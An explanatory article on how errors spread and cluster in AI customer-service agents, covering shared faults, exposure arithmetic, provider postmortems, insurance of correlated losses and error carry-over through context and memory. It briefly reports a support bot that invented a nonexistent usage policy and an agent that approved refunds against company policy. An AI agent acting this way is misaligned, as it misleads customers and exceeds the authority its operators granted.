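# How errors spread and cluster in AI agents that serve customers

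## What a customer-facing agent is made of and how its errors are counted

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and can look things up or act for them, for example by issuing a refund. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company adds written instructions, its own documents, links to its order and billing systems, and a way to bring in a member of staff. These agents are now common. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders by Sinch, a communications-software vendor, in which nearly two-thirds already had agents running and 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. T-Mobile's director of AI engineering told a conference in May 2026 that AI handles over 200,000 of the company's conversations a day,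 as Shibu (2026) reported in *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’*.

A company normally runs all those conversations through the same model, with the same instructions and documents. A defect in any of these can make the agent give many people the same wrong answer. Often the wrong answers cluster around one kind of question, phrasing, language or account state, while everyone else gets good service. Other errors have no discernible pattern. For example, the agent might answer the same question correctly 99 times out of 100 and get it wrong once.

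### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online retailer writes that last week she returned a kettle she had paid for partly with a gift card, and asks when she will get her money back.

Before the model receives that message, the agent's software puts the system prompt in front of it. This prompt contains the company's standing instructions on tone, on what the agent may promise, and on when to bring in a person. Every customer's conversation starts with the same prompt. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent in live use in enough detail to follow the message from there.

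For memory, their agent reads the stored history of the conversation and trims it to a fixed number of turns and characters, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *HADA* (2025), a design for AI agents that support decisions, keeps short-term memory inside that window and long-term memory in an outside database. Each customer's memory is separate, but the same trimming rule applies to all customers, so a limit that is too tight could drop the gift card from the conversation of anyone who mentioned it early and then wrote at length.

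The language model then sorts the message into one of seven kinds of request, notes which facts about the customer it needs, and rewrites the message as a search query. Two look-ups run in parallel. One, called retrieval, searches the company's bank of frequently asked questions, both by matching words and by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and merges the results into a list of 50 candidates, which a second model re-orders. The other look-up reads permitted fields from the customer's record and checks them against the company's rules. The fields are specific to each customer, but all customers share the question bank, the search settings and the rules.

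Given the candidate entries, the model picks one of three actions: answer from one of them, ask a clarifying question, or hand over to a person. If it answers, the software takes the reply text from the chosen entry, sometimes with a summary written by the model. Other designs rely more on the model. In *ShopEase* (2026), a support system for businesses, the model writes the reply from the retrieved policy and the customer's details, after a separate step decides whether the case needs a person.

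A wrong answer can start at any of these stages. Wu and colleagues traced 309 past queries through their agent and found the right entry among the 50 candidates about 97% of the time, but at the top of the re-ordered list only 56% of the time. The model, which reads further down the list, chose correctly in 81% of cases. Using a different model changed the 81% figure by less than one percentage point, and they concluded that document order mattered more than model size. Their later test on 200 complete conversations only partly supports this. Better ordering raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.5%, while keeping the old ordering and retraining the model that makes the final choice raised it to 90.5%.

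Tool calls let an agent act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "refund this amount on this order", and ordinary software carries it out. The Australian telecoms company Superloop has two agents that can do effectively everything its human staff can once a customer has proved who they are, its chief commercial officer said in iTnews' *Superloop self-serve AI resolutions top 330,000 cases*. The order number and amount are specific to one customer, but all customers' requests run through the same code, so a refund tool that miscounts gift cards will do so for everyone who used one.

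Some systems have one more shared part that comes before all the others, a store of ready answers. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a public-service assistant for mass gatherings, checks each query against its store first. If it finds a confident match, it returns the stored answer without running a language model.

The last step is hand-over to a person. In Wu and colleagues' agent, the model can propose a hand-over, but fixed code decides, based on how often the agent has asked for clarification and how often the customer has asked for a human. The law is starting to regulate this step. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), California's AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect a customer to a human or schedule a return call, and each breach can cost a company up to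 $5,000.

Companies often publish the share of conversations that end without handing the customer to a person. Airbnb's chief executive put it at 45% in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Superloop gives about two-thirds, and Salesforce (2026) gives an average of 76% for Fin, an agent it had just bought. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a customer who leaves satisfied with a wrong refund date still counts as resolved. Agents at different companies can also share models. Fin's maker, for example, trains its own family of models and has more than 30,000 business customers.

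### Fault, error, trigger and slice

Suppose the retailer changed its gift-card rule in spring and nobody updated the help page. The outdated page is a *fault*, which is a defect in something many conversations share, whether the model, its instructions, a document, a tool or the servers. An *error* is a wrong answer or action in one conversation. Here, the agent makes an error when it tells the woman with the kettle that all her money will go back to her bank card. Air Canada's chatbot made one when it gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

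The outdated page does no harm to people who paid by bank card alone. The gift card is the *trigger*, meaning the feature of an input or its surrounding conditions that makes a fault produce errors. A slow order system or a half-finished software update can also be a trigger. The *trigger share* is the fraction of all conversations in which the trigger is present.

A *slice* is a subset of conversations that share a feature, such as topic, language or the tool the agent used. The analyst chooses the slices and may pick one that matches an error's trigger exactly, or one that is unrelated to the trigger and so reveals no pattern.

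Counting errors requires a definition of error. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes unacceptable conduct, such as an unauthorised action, as well as wrong outcomes. In their view, an agent that recognises it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person has succeeded.

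Counting errors by conversation rather than by turn (one customer message and its reply) can double the error rate. In an early trial of their instructions, Wu and colleagues replayed 200 conversations containing 578 turns. The agent got 89.8% of turns right, an error rate of about 10%. It got only 79.0% of conversations right, an error rate of 21%, because a conversation passed only if every turn in it did. An error here means a failure in one conversation, so a conversation with two wrong replies counts as one error.

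An error count also needs a denominator. Using California's records of self-driving test cars, Pan and colleagues show that manufacturers rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number per mile driven. For a customer-facing agent, a hundred complaints about gift cards represent a much higher complaint rate if a hundred people asked about them than if fifty thousand did.

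### From one input to the overall error rate

Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly by chance from a range of likely ones, so an agent can answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next. The agent's *per-input error probability*, p(x), is the chance that it errs on a given run of input x. If 600 out of 1,000 runs go wrong, p(x) is about 0.6. The input x is everything particular to the conversation that reaches the agent, including the customer's words, the history and the account fields.

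Some inputs are far more common than others. Write w(x) for the share of traffic that consists of input x, with all the shares adding up to 1. The *overall error rate* is then the average of p(x) over the traffic the agent actually receives:

overall error rate = Σ w(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

Nobody can list every input, so analysts group similar ones into types. The same formula works for types if p is the average within each type. It also works inside a single slice if the shares are rescaled to add up to 1 there.

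### Three agents with the same rate

A retailer's agent might handle 10,000 conversations a day with an overall error rate of about 1%. One type of question, such as refunds on gift-card purchases, might make up 1% of these, or 100 conversations a day. Three very different agents could fit this description.

| | Error probability on the gift-card type (100 a day) | Error probability on everything else (9,900 a day) | Errors per day |
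|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1% | 1 + 99 = 100 |
| Agent B | 100% | 0% | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Agent C | 60% | 0.4% | 60 + 39.6 ≈ 100 |

Agent A errs at random on 1% of inputs of every type. Agent B errs on every gift-card input and on no others. Agent C mixes the two patterns. On gift-card inputs, its search might return the outdated page 60% of the time and the current one otherwise, and it also makes a few unrelated errors scattered across all other conversations.

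The 1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, and it is probably too low. When reviewers checked a sample of live conversations from Wu and colleagues' agent, they passed 89.52% and failed roughly one in ten. The simpler system it replaced had a pass rate of 79.00%.

The retailer cannot tell from the daily error total which agent it has. If customers arrive independently of one another, a conversation picked at random has about a 1% chance of going wrong under all three agents, and each agent's daily total varies by about 10 either side of 100. Customers would notice a difference, though. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a gift card from agent A can ask again and will almost certainly get the right one. Agent B will give her a wrong answer every time she asks. If she asks agent C twice, both answers will be wrong 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

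The three agents' error counts also diverge when traffic changes. If a holiday promotion doubles the gift-card share to 2%, agent A still makes about 100 errors a day, while agent B makes 200 and agent C about 159, with no change to the software. An overall error rate depends on the traffic as well as the agent, so a rate measured in October may not hold in December.

The agents also differ in how their errors can be repaired. Agent A has no page to correct. Correcting the help page removes all of agent B's errors and about 60 of agent C's, leaving agent C with some 40 errors a day that have no common cause.

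Whether error rates by slice reveal this pattern depends on how the conversations are split. If refund questions are 10% of traffic, agent B's error rate on them is 10%, which someone should notice. If the same conversations are split by language, the error rate may be 1% in every slice, provided that gift cards are equally popular among speakers of each language. Statisticians use the intraclass correlation to measure how far errors concentrate on particular inputs. It is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

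### How a team of people differs

Suppose 200 clerks do the same work, each handling 50 conversations a day. A clerk who has misunderstood the gift-card rule gets a question about it about once every two days and answers it wrongly each time. The other 199 answer it correctly, and a customer who calls back will probably reach one of them. Such mistakes are partly independent, and each does little damage.

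The clerks' errors are only partly independent, however, because the clerks had the same training and read from the same script. If the script has the gift-card rule wrong and all 200 follow it, they give about 100 wrong answers a day, the same pattern as agent B's. Shared faults are much older than AI, but an agent's conversations have more in common than the clerks' do. A misreading that would have been limited to one clerk is now in the model that answers every customer.

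Adding a second AI agent to check the first may help less than it appears to. If two agents each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case only once in 10,000 cases. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates in this way without evidence of independence, and cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. If both agents miss exactly the same cases, the pair still misses one in 100.

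## How one fault reaches many conversations

The retailer's outdated help page harms only customers whose questions bring it up. A fault in the order system, the instructions or the servers would reach a different group, perhaps a much larger one. Four numbers determine how large:

customers affected = conversations per day × trigger share × error probability given the trigger × days until the fix

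For agent C this comes to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.6, or 60 customers for each day the page stays wrong. If the retailer takes ten days to notice and correct it, about 600 people will have received a wrong answer. This count excludes agent C's other 40 or so errors a day, which are scattered.

The formula counts conversations, so it gives the number of customers only if each customer asks once. Someone who asks agent C twice has an 84% chance of at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) and gets 1.2 wrong answers on average. If the trigger share changes while the fault is live, an analyst has to calculate the count for each day and add them up. For example, if the holiday promotion that doubles gift-card questions covers the last five of the ten days, the total is 900 instead of 600.

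### Documents, tools and stored answers

A wrong or outdated document affects the conversations in which the search finds it and the model relies on it. These usually concern one narrow topic, so the trigger share is small. The fault can last many days, though, because the page looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the rule has changed. An expiry date on every page would shorten that time. Keeping each rule in only one place also helps, since two pages that disagree can produce agent C's pattern.

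Tools mostly do the same thing every time, so a refund tool that miscounts gift cards will get almost every refund involving them wrong, however well the model has interpreted the customer's message. A mistaken payment is also harder to reverse than a mistaken statement. A company can have the tool compare each refund with the original payment and set a daily total above which the tool stops and waits for a member of staff. The daily limit works even against faults that nobody has anticipated.

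An agent that reuses stored answers, as the mass-gathering assistant KumbhDoot does, may match questions too loosely, so that someone who paid *with* a gift card gets the stored answer about returning one. The stored answer may also be wrong, in which case the agent repeats the error each time it reuses the answer. Suppose 500 customers a day ask the same question and the model gets it wrong 1% of the time. If it writes a new answer for each of them, about five customers a day get a wrong one. If the software stores the first answer every morning and reuses it until midnight, the average is still five a day, but the errors all fall on about one day in 100, when all 500 customers get the wrong answer.

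A shorter storage time limits the damage, as does emptying the store whenever a source document changes. Answers that depend on a customer's account shouldn't go into it at all. Stored answers do have one real advantage here, which is that a person who checks one of them has checked it for all 500 customers. (An agent can also write its own mistakes into a customer's memory record, which spreads them over time and not across customers.)

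### The model and its instructions

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. A fault in them, such as a wrong fact or a bad habit with one kind of phrasing, is present in every conversation at every company using the model, though it does harm only in conversations that trigger it. A company that rents the model can't correct the weights, but it can stay on an older version, try a new one on a small part of its traffic, or work around the fault with an instruction in the system prompt.

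The workaround can itself become a fault. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. The drop also appeared in the older Opus 4.6, which had the same prompt but was less wordy. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it, and has since told its developers to confine instructions meant for one model to that model.

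A fault in the system prompt can reach every conversation, giving it a trigger share of 1. A 3% drop on a coding test is weak evidence about refunds, but if a prompt change led to three more wrong answers in every hundred conversations, the retailer would have 300 extra errors a day, five times as many as the gift-card page causes. Those errors might also be spread so evenly that no slice of conversations looked unusual. Trying each new prompt on a random fraction of conversations first would limit the number of people exposed.

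### Servers: Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

A provider runs its model on many servers, often of several kinds, and a fault in one kind affects the requests sent to it. The most detailed public account of such faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It covers the Claude models in general, not customer service, but other companies' customer service agents can run on the same servers.

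On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which sent more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. The fault itself had not changed, but in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the initial share.

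The share of people affected was larger still. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low rate of misrouting can affect many users if they each send many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual routing, however, was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups as well. For a given number of misrouted requests, stickiness means fewer people are affected, but each of them more badly. In customer service, it would also make the usual advice to try again less useful, because the second attempt would probably reach the same faulty server.

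On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the second bug, a settings error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose each fragment of text, the software first finds the most likely candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The bug sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, so that the most likely fragment dropped out. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. In late August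 2025, engineers rewrote the surrounding code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. To a customer, these failures would look just like agent A's random errors, but they had a single cause that engineers could remove. The trigger lay in the technical conditions around the message, so nobody would have found it by reading the conversation.

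Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. Before a release, the company runs standard tests, makes spot checks and gives the change to a small "canary" group of users. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result still passed. Anthropic doesn't explain why the canary releases didn't reveal the problem. One likely reason is that a fault with a trigger share of 0.8% affects only eight canary requests in a thousand. Another likely reason is that a later change, which the company considered routine, caused the big increase in affected requests.

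The users' reports were also confusing, because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many people saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't at first connect them with that day's change in load balancing.

After the diagnosis, Anthropic released the routing fix on 4 September, but it reached all of the company's own platform only on 16 September and Amazon's on 18 September. The last term of the exposure formula runs until the last server has the fix. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

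### The complaints of spring 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users were complaining again, and the complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). There were again three overlapping causes, but this time all were in the product software around the model, and companies that sent requests directly to the model were unaffected. The length limit in the system prompt was the last of the three.

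The first was a deliberate choice. Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter delays. Users could change the setting back, and the company added several notices to remind them, but most kept the new default.

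The other cause was a bug in how the software handled pauses. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The model continued the task but lost its record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Testers could easily miss the same fault in the retailer's agent because they type one message after another, while a customer may take hours to reply.

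The six faults differed a good deal in who inherited them and for how long:

| Fault | Conversations that inherited it | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August 2025 until the fix of 4 September, which took up to two more weeks to reach all platforms |
| Unlikely text made likely | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on TPU servers | From 25 August 2025 to 28 August (Opus models) or 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
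| Likeliest text dropped | Some Haiku 3.5 requests, possibly some for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August 2025 to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Lower default effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | Claude Code sessions on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

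In both years, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary grumbling, and its tests initially failed to show the problem. The pause bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions, so engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 were mostly about servers, which may be why they didn't help much with faults in the product software. Fortune (2026) reported that the weeks of poor performance and the company's slow response were testing the loyalty of its developers. Anthropic now says more of its staff will use the same version as the public, and it will introduce risky changes gradually.

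These accounts are unusually frank, but the company at fault wrote both, and outsiders cannot check the percentages. Only the 2025 account gives a share of users affected, and neither gives the number of people.

### Air Canada and Cursor

The two most famous errors by customer-facing chatbots are much less well documented. Each came to light through a single wrong answer, and no one established how many other customers got the same one.

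*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned advice from the airline's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full fare, applied for the reduced fare, and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

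Whether the chatbot told other people the same thing depends on how it worked, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about that. If the reply was a fixed text, everyone who asked the question would have received it. If a language model composed it, perhaps only some would have. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the policy as the chatbot's fabrication, but a fixed text is at least as plausible because the conversation took place in November 2022 and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that month. On 8 February 2023, 89 days after the conversation, an airline representative admitted to Moffatt that the words were misleading and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, which also suggests that the fault could repeat. The tribunal had no reason to ask how many other grieving travellers had used the chatbot in those 89 days, and its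 decision gives no figure.

Cursor is an AI programming tool made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 a timing fault in its login software created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and users who moved between computers were logged out. Some emailed support. An AI agent that signed itself "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature, in an email that eWeek quotes from a Reddit post. No such policy existed. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised. The company refunded the developer who had raised the matter and began to label the AI's emails as AI-written.

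Accounts differ on how many people "Sam" misinformed. According to The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, "some folks" got the reply, while PYMNTS mentions one developer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says the bot "reportedly" invented the policy, and Anysphere doesn't seem to have published a count. Sam could plausibly have repeated the error, because the login fault led a series of customers to ask it the same puzzling question. But most people who heard about the policy probably read about it on a forum, and one wrong email would have been enough to start that discussion.

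Published counts of affected customers are hard to find for 2026 as well. The closest case is in Amla's *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent that began to approve refunds against company policy. Amla doesn't name the company or say how many refunds were involved, and works for Kyndryl, a consultancy that sells help with such problems, so the story is weak evidence of how often this happens. In September 2026, the British telecoms regulator Ofcom reported in *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* that there was limited evidence so far of AI as a systemic cause of problems in the industry. It also noted that telecoms companies were generally restricting what their AI could do, which may be part of the reason.

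Counts may also be missing because companies don't look, or because they look and don't publish. The law could change this. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that after one wrong answer, a company may, depending on the circumstances, have to find out whether other users were affected and remedy the harm.

### Faults shared across companies

Thousands of companies build their agents on a handful of models, so a fault in one model or its servers can reach customers of businesses that have nothing else in common. According to Anthropic, the misrouting of 2025 also reached Amazon and Google, which offer Claude on their own cloud platforms, though on a far smaller scale. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The two other bugs affected neither platform. Separate servers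 and routing evidently gave considerable protection, but they would not protect against a fault in the weights, which are the same on every platform. A company could keep a second model from another provider in reserve, although different models also make some of the same mistakes.

Insurers worry more about a shared fault than about any single wrong answer. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through its AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the losses come from one shared fault with a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer loses $1 billion all at once about once a century. It can set aside money for ten or so claims a year fairly easily, but a $1 billion loss could ruin it.

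Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in late 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder reported that he spoke of 1,000 or even 10,000 correlated claims.

Three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for claims arising from AI agents and chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). These requests were partly precautionary. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Chubb addressed simultaneous losses more directly. It agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded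 events that could have widespread effects at the same time, Tom's Hardware reported. In a guide for risk managers, Chubb warns that AI errors "replicate across transactions".

Standard exclusions for generative AI followed in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies and, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A wrong refund date causes none of these, and any financial loss from it would more naturally fall under cover for professional errors. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to that cover too.

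Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026 that Munich Re's has limits of up to $50 million, which would be plenty for the retailer but very little for the maker of a model that thousands of companies use. According to a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, operational errors with a clear cause and limited losses look insurable, while failures that strike many organisations together are much harder to cover. Concern about these widespread failures is so far based on reasoning about shared models, not on a record of such claims. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* also presents thousands of simultaneous claims as a possibility.

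Even inside one company, an insurer has to decide whether a repeated error is one loss or many. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan explain that a policy may treat the losses from one system fault as a single claim, with one limit and one deductible (the part the policyholder pays), or as many separate claims. Suppose the 600 people whom agent C misinformed in ten days cost the retailer $50 each, and its policy has a $10,000 deductible. The insurer pays $20,000 if the losses count as a single $30,000 claim, but nothing if they count as 600 claims of $50, because each is below the deductible.

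## How an error is carried forward through context, memory and retraining

Each of agent C's wrong answers about gift cards comes directly from the outdated help page, so Monday's wrong answers don't affect Tuesday's. The errors stop once someone corrects the page.

When an error is carried forward, the error itself becomes an input to later behaviour. Suppose the agent has told the woman with the kettle that all her money will go back to her bank card. That reply is now part of the conversation, which the agent reads before writing its next reply. The software may also save the exchange as an example to follow with other customers, and the company may later train a new model on the transcript. The wrong answer can then cause others even after the company corrects the page.

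### Within one conversation

If the woman next asks whether she can throw away the gift card, an agent that has promised to refund the money to her bank card will probably say yes. That answer follows from the first, but it could cost her part of the refund.

Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely even when nothing logically connects them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

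The models' accuracy evidently fell as the task went on. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until about turn 69.

Models tend to do worse on long texts anyway, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They filled in the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were still almost perfect. As the fraction of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, and making models bigger didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce likely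 continuations, and a list full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Models that reason at length before answering were the exception. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode did just as well on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their earlier work had mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this task needs only the latest total. A refund agent that sees only recent turns might lose track of the gift card.

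Adding numbers is very different from serving customers, but Sinha and colleagues also reviewed notes on failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that about 20%, 48% and 33% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the 33% coming from WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are rough estimates, and a model may repeat a mistake simply because the task is still too hard for it.

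Since the strongest models now reason before they answer, the problem might seem to be mostly over. Newer models still depend heavily on what the history tells them, though. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents at 319 points where they had just entered a wrong value in a planning task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers counted how many of the next few entries ended up right:

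| What the new model saw | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The history as it was, mistake included | 50% |
| The same history plus an empty note | 51% |
| The same history plus a note naming the mistake and the right value | 66% |
| A history altered to look as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The plan held the wrong value in all four cases, so this isn't a test of self-conditioning. It is relevant to repairs, though, because software that removes mistakes from an agent's history may do harm if the mistaken refund or order still stands. The note worked much better, but it included the right answer, which a live system often doesn't have.

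In their other experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had tried to change a database and altered the message reporting the result. When the change hadn't happened, a false report of success cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a false report of failure cut the share from 49% to 38%. When the step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true confirmation. For a retailer, a duplicate row could mean a second refund. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which may explain some of the duplicates, but a refund tool that rejects repeat payments on one order would still be a sensible precaution.

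Agents can also repeat errors in cruder ways. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, because they can copy its exact text. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), models also repeat their own mistakes when the user doesn't correct them, and more so as the chat gets longer. Customers are badly placed to make such corrections. For example, the woman with the kettle asked about her refund because she didn't know the rule.

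Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, looked for such chains in 310 runs of agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. They checked each run for 14 kinds of failure. Failed runs averaged 2.6 kinds with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. They describe the GPT-OSS-120B runs as cascades, in which a small early mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions "poisons the context" and the agent ends up far from its assigned task.

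That may be right, but counting the kinds of failure doesn't show whether one mistake led to another or they were separate. GPT-OSS-120B was also by far the weakest of the three models, and a weak model would make more unrelated mistakes too. Its average recall (roughly, the share of correct causes found) was 12%, against 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B also lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, which could cause several kinds of failure at once. Even Gemini's failures, which Sebin and colleagues call isolated, involved more than two kinds on average.

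Customer-service conversations are usually much shorter than any of these tasks. The 200 that Wu and colleagues replayed averaged about three turns. Their agent got 59 turns wrong across 42 conversations. If errors were independent and all conversations were equally long, about 53 would have contained at least one error. The errors were therefore somewhat clustered, which could be because one error led to another, or because some customers asked harder questions or wrote more often.

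### From one customer to the next

An agent can carry a mistake much further if it saves the mistake to memory. In the mildest case, the note concerns one customer and stays in that customer's record. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that a wrong fact in memory is just as relevant and recent as the right one would be, so filtering notes by relevance or age can't separate the two. It proposes checking whether the original conversation supports each note before storing it.

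An error in a memory shared across customers can affect any of them. Some agents store finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new requests. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents: one that answers questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was correct.

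The researchers ran each agent through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks with different rules for what to store:

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a starting set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

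Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, though the network agent did only slightly worse. To test whether errors in memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced their outputs with correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start, and its lead kept growing both when the agent stored everything and when a language model chose what to store. This is good evidence that the agent was passing on its errors through memory.

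Most companies can't use the strict check, because it needs the right answer to every question. When a language model approved new memories instead, the health-records agent's accuracy nearly doubled, but the driving agent performed worse than with no new memories. Using the language model to delete bad records later was even riskier. For the network agent, deleting records with a poor history raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% under the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model did the checking.

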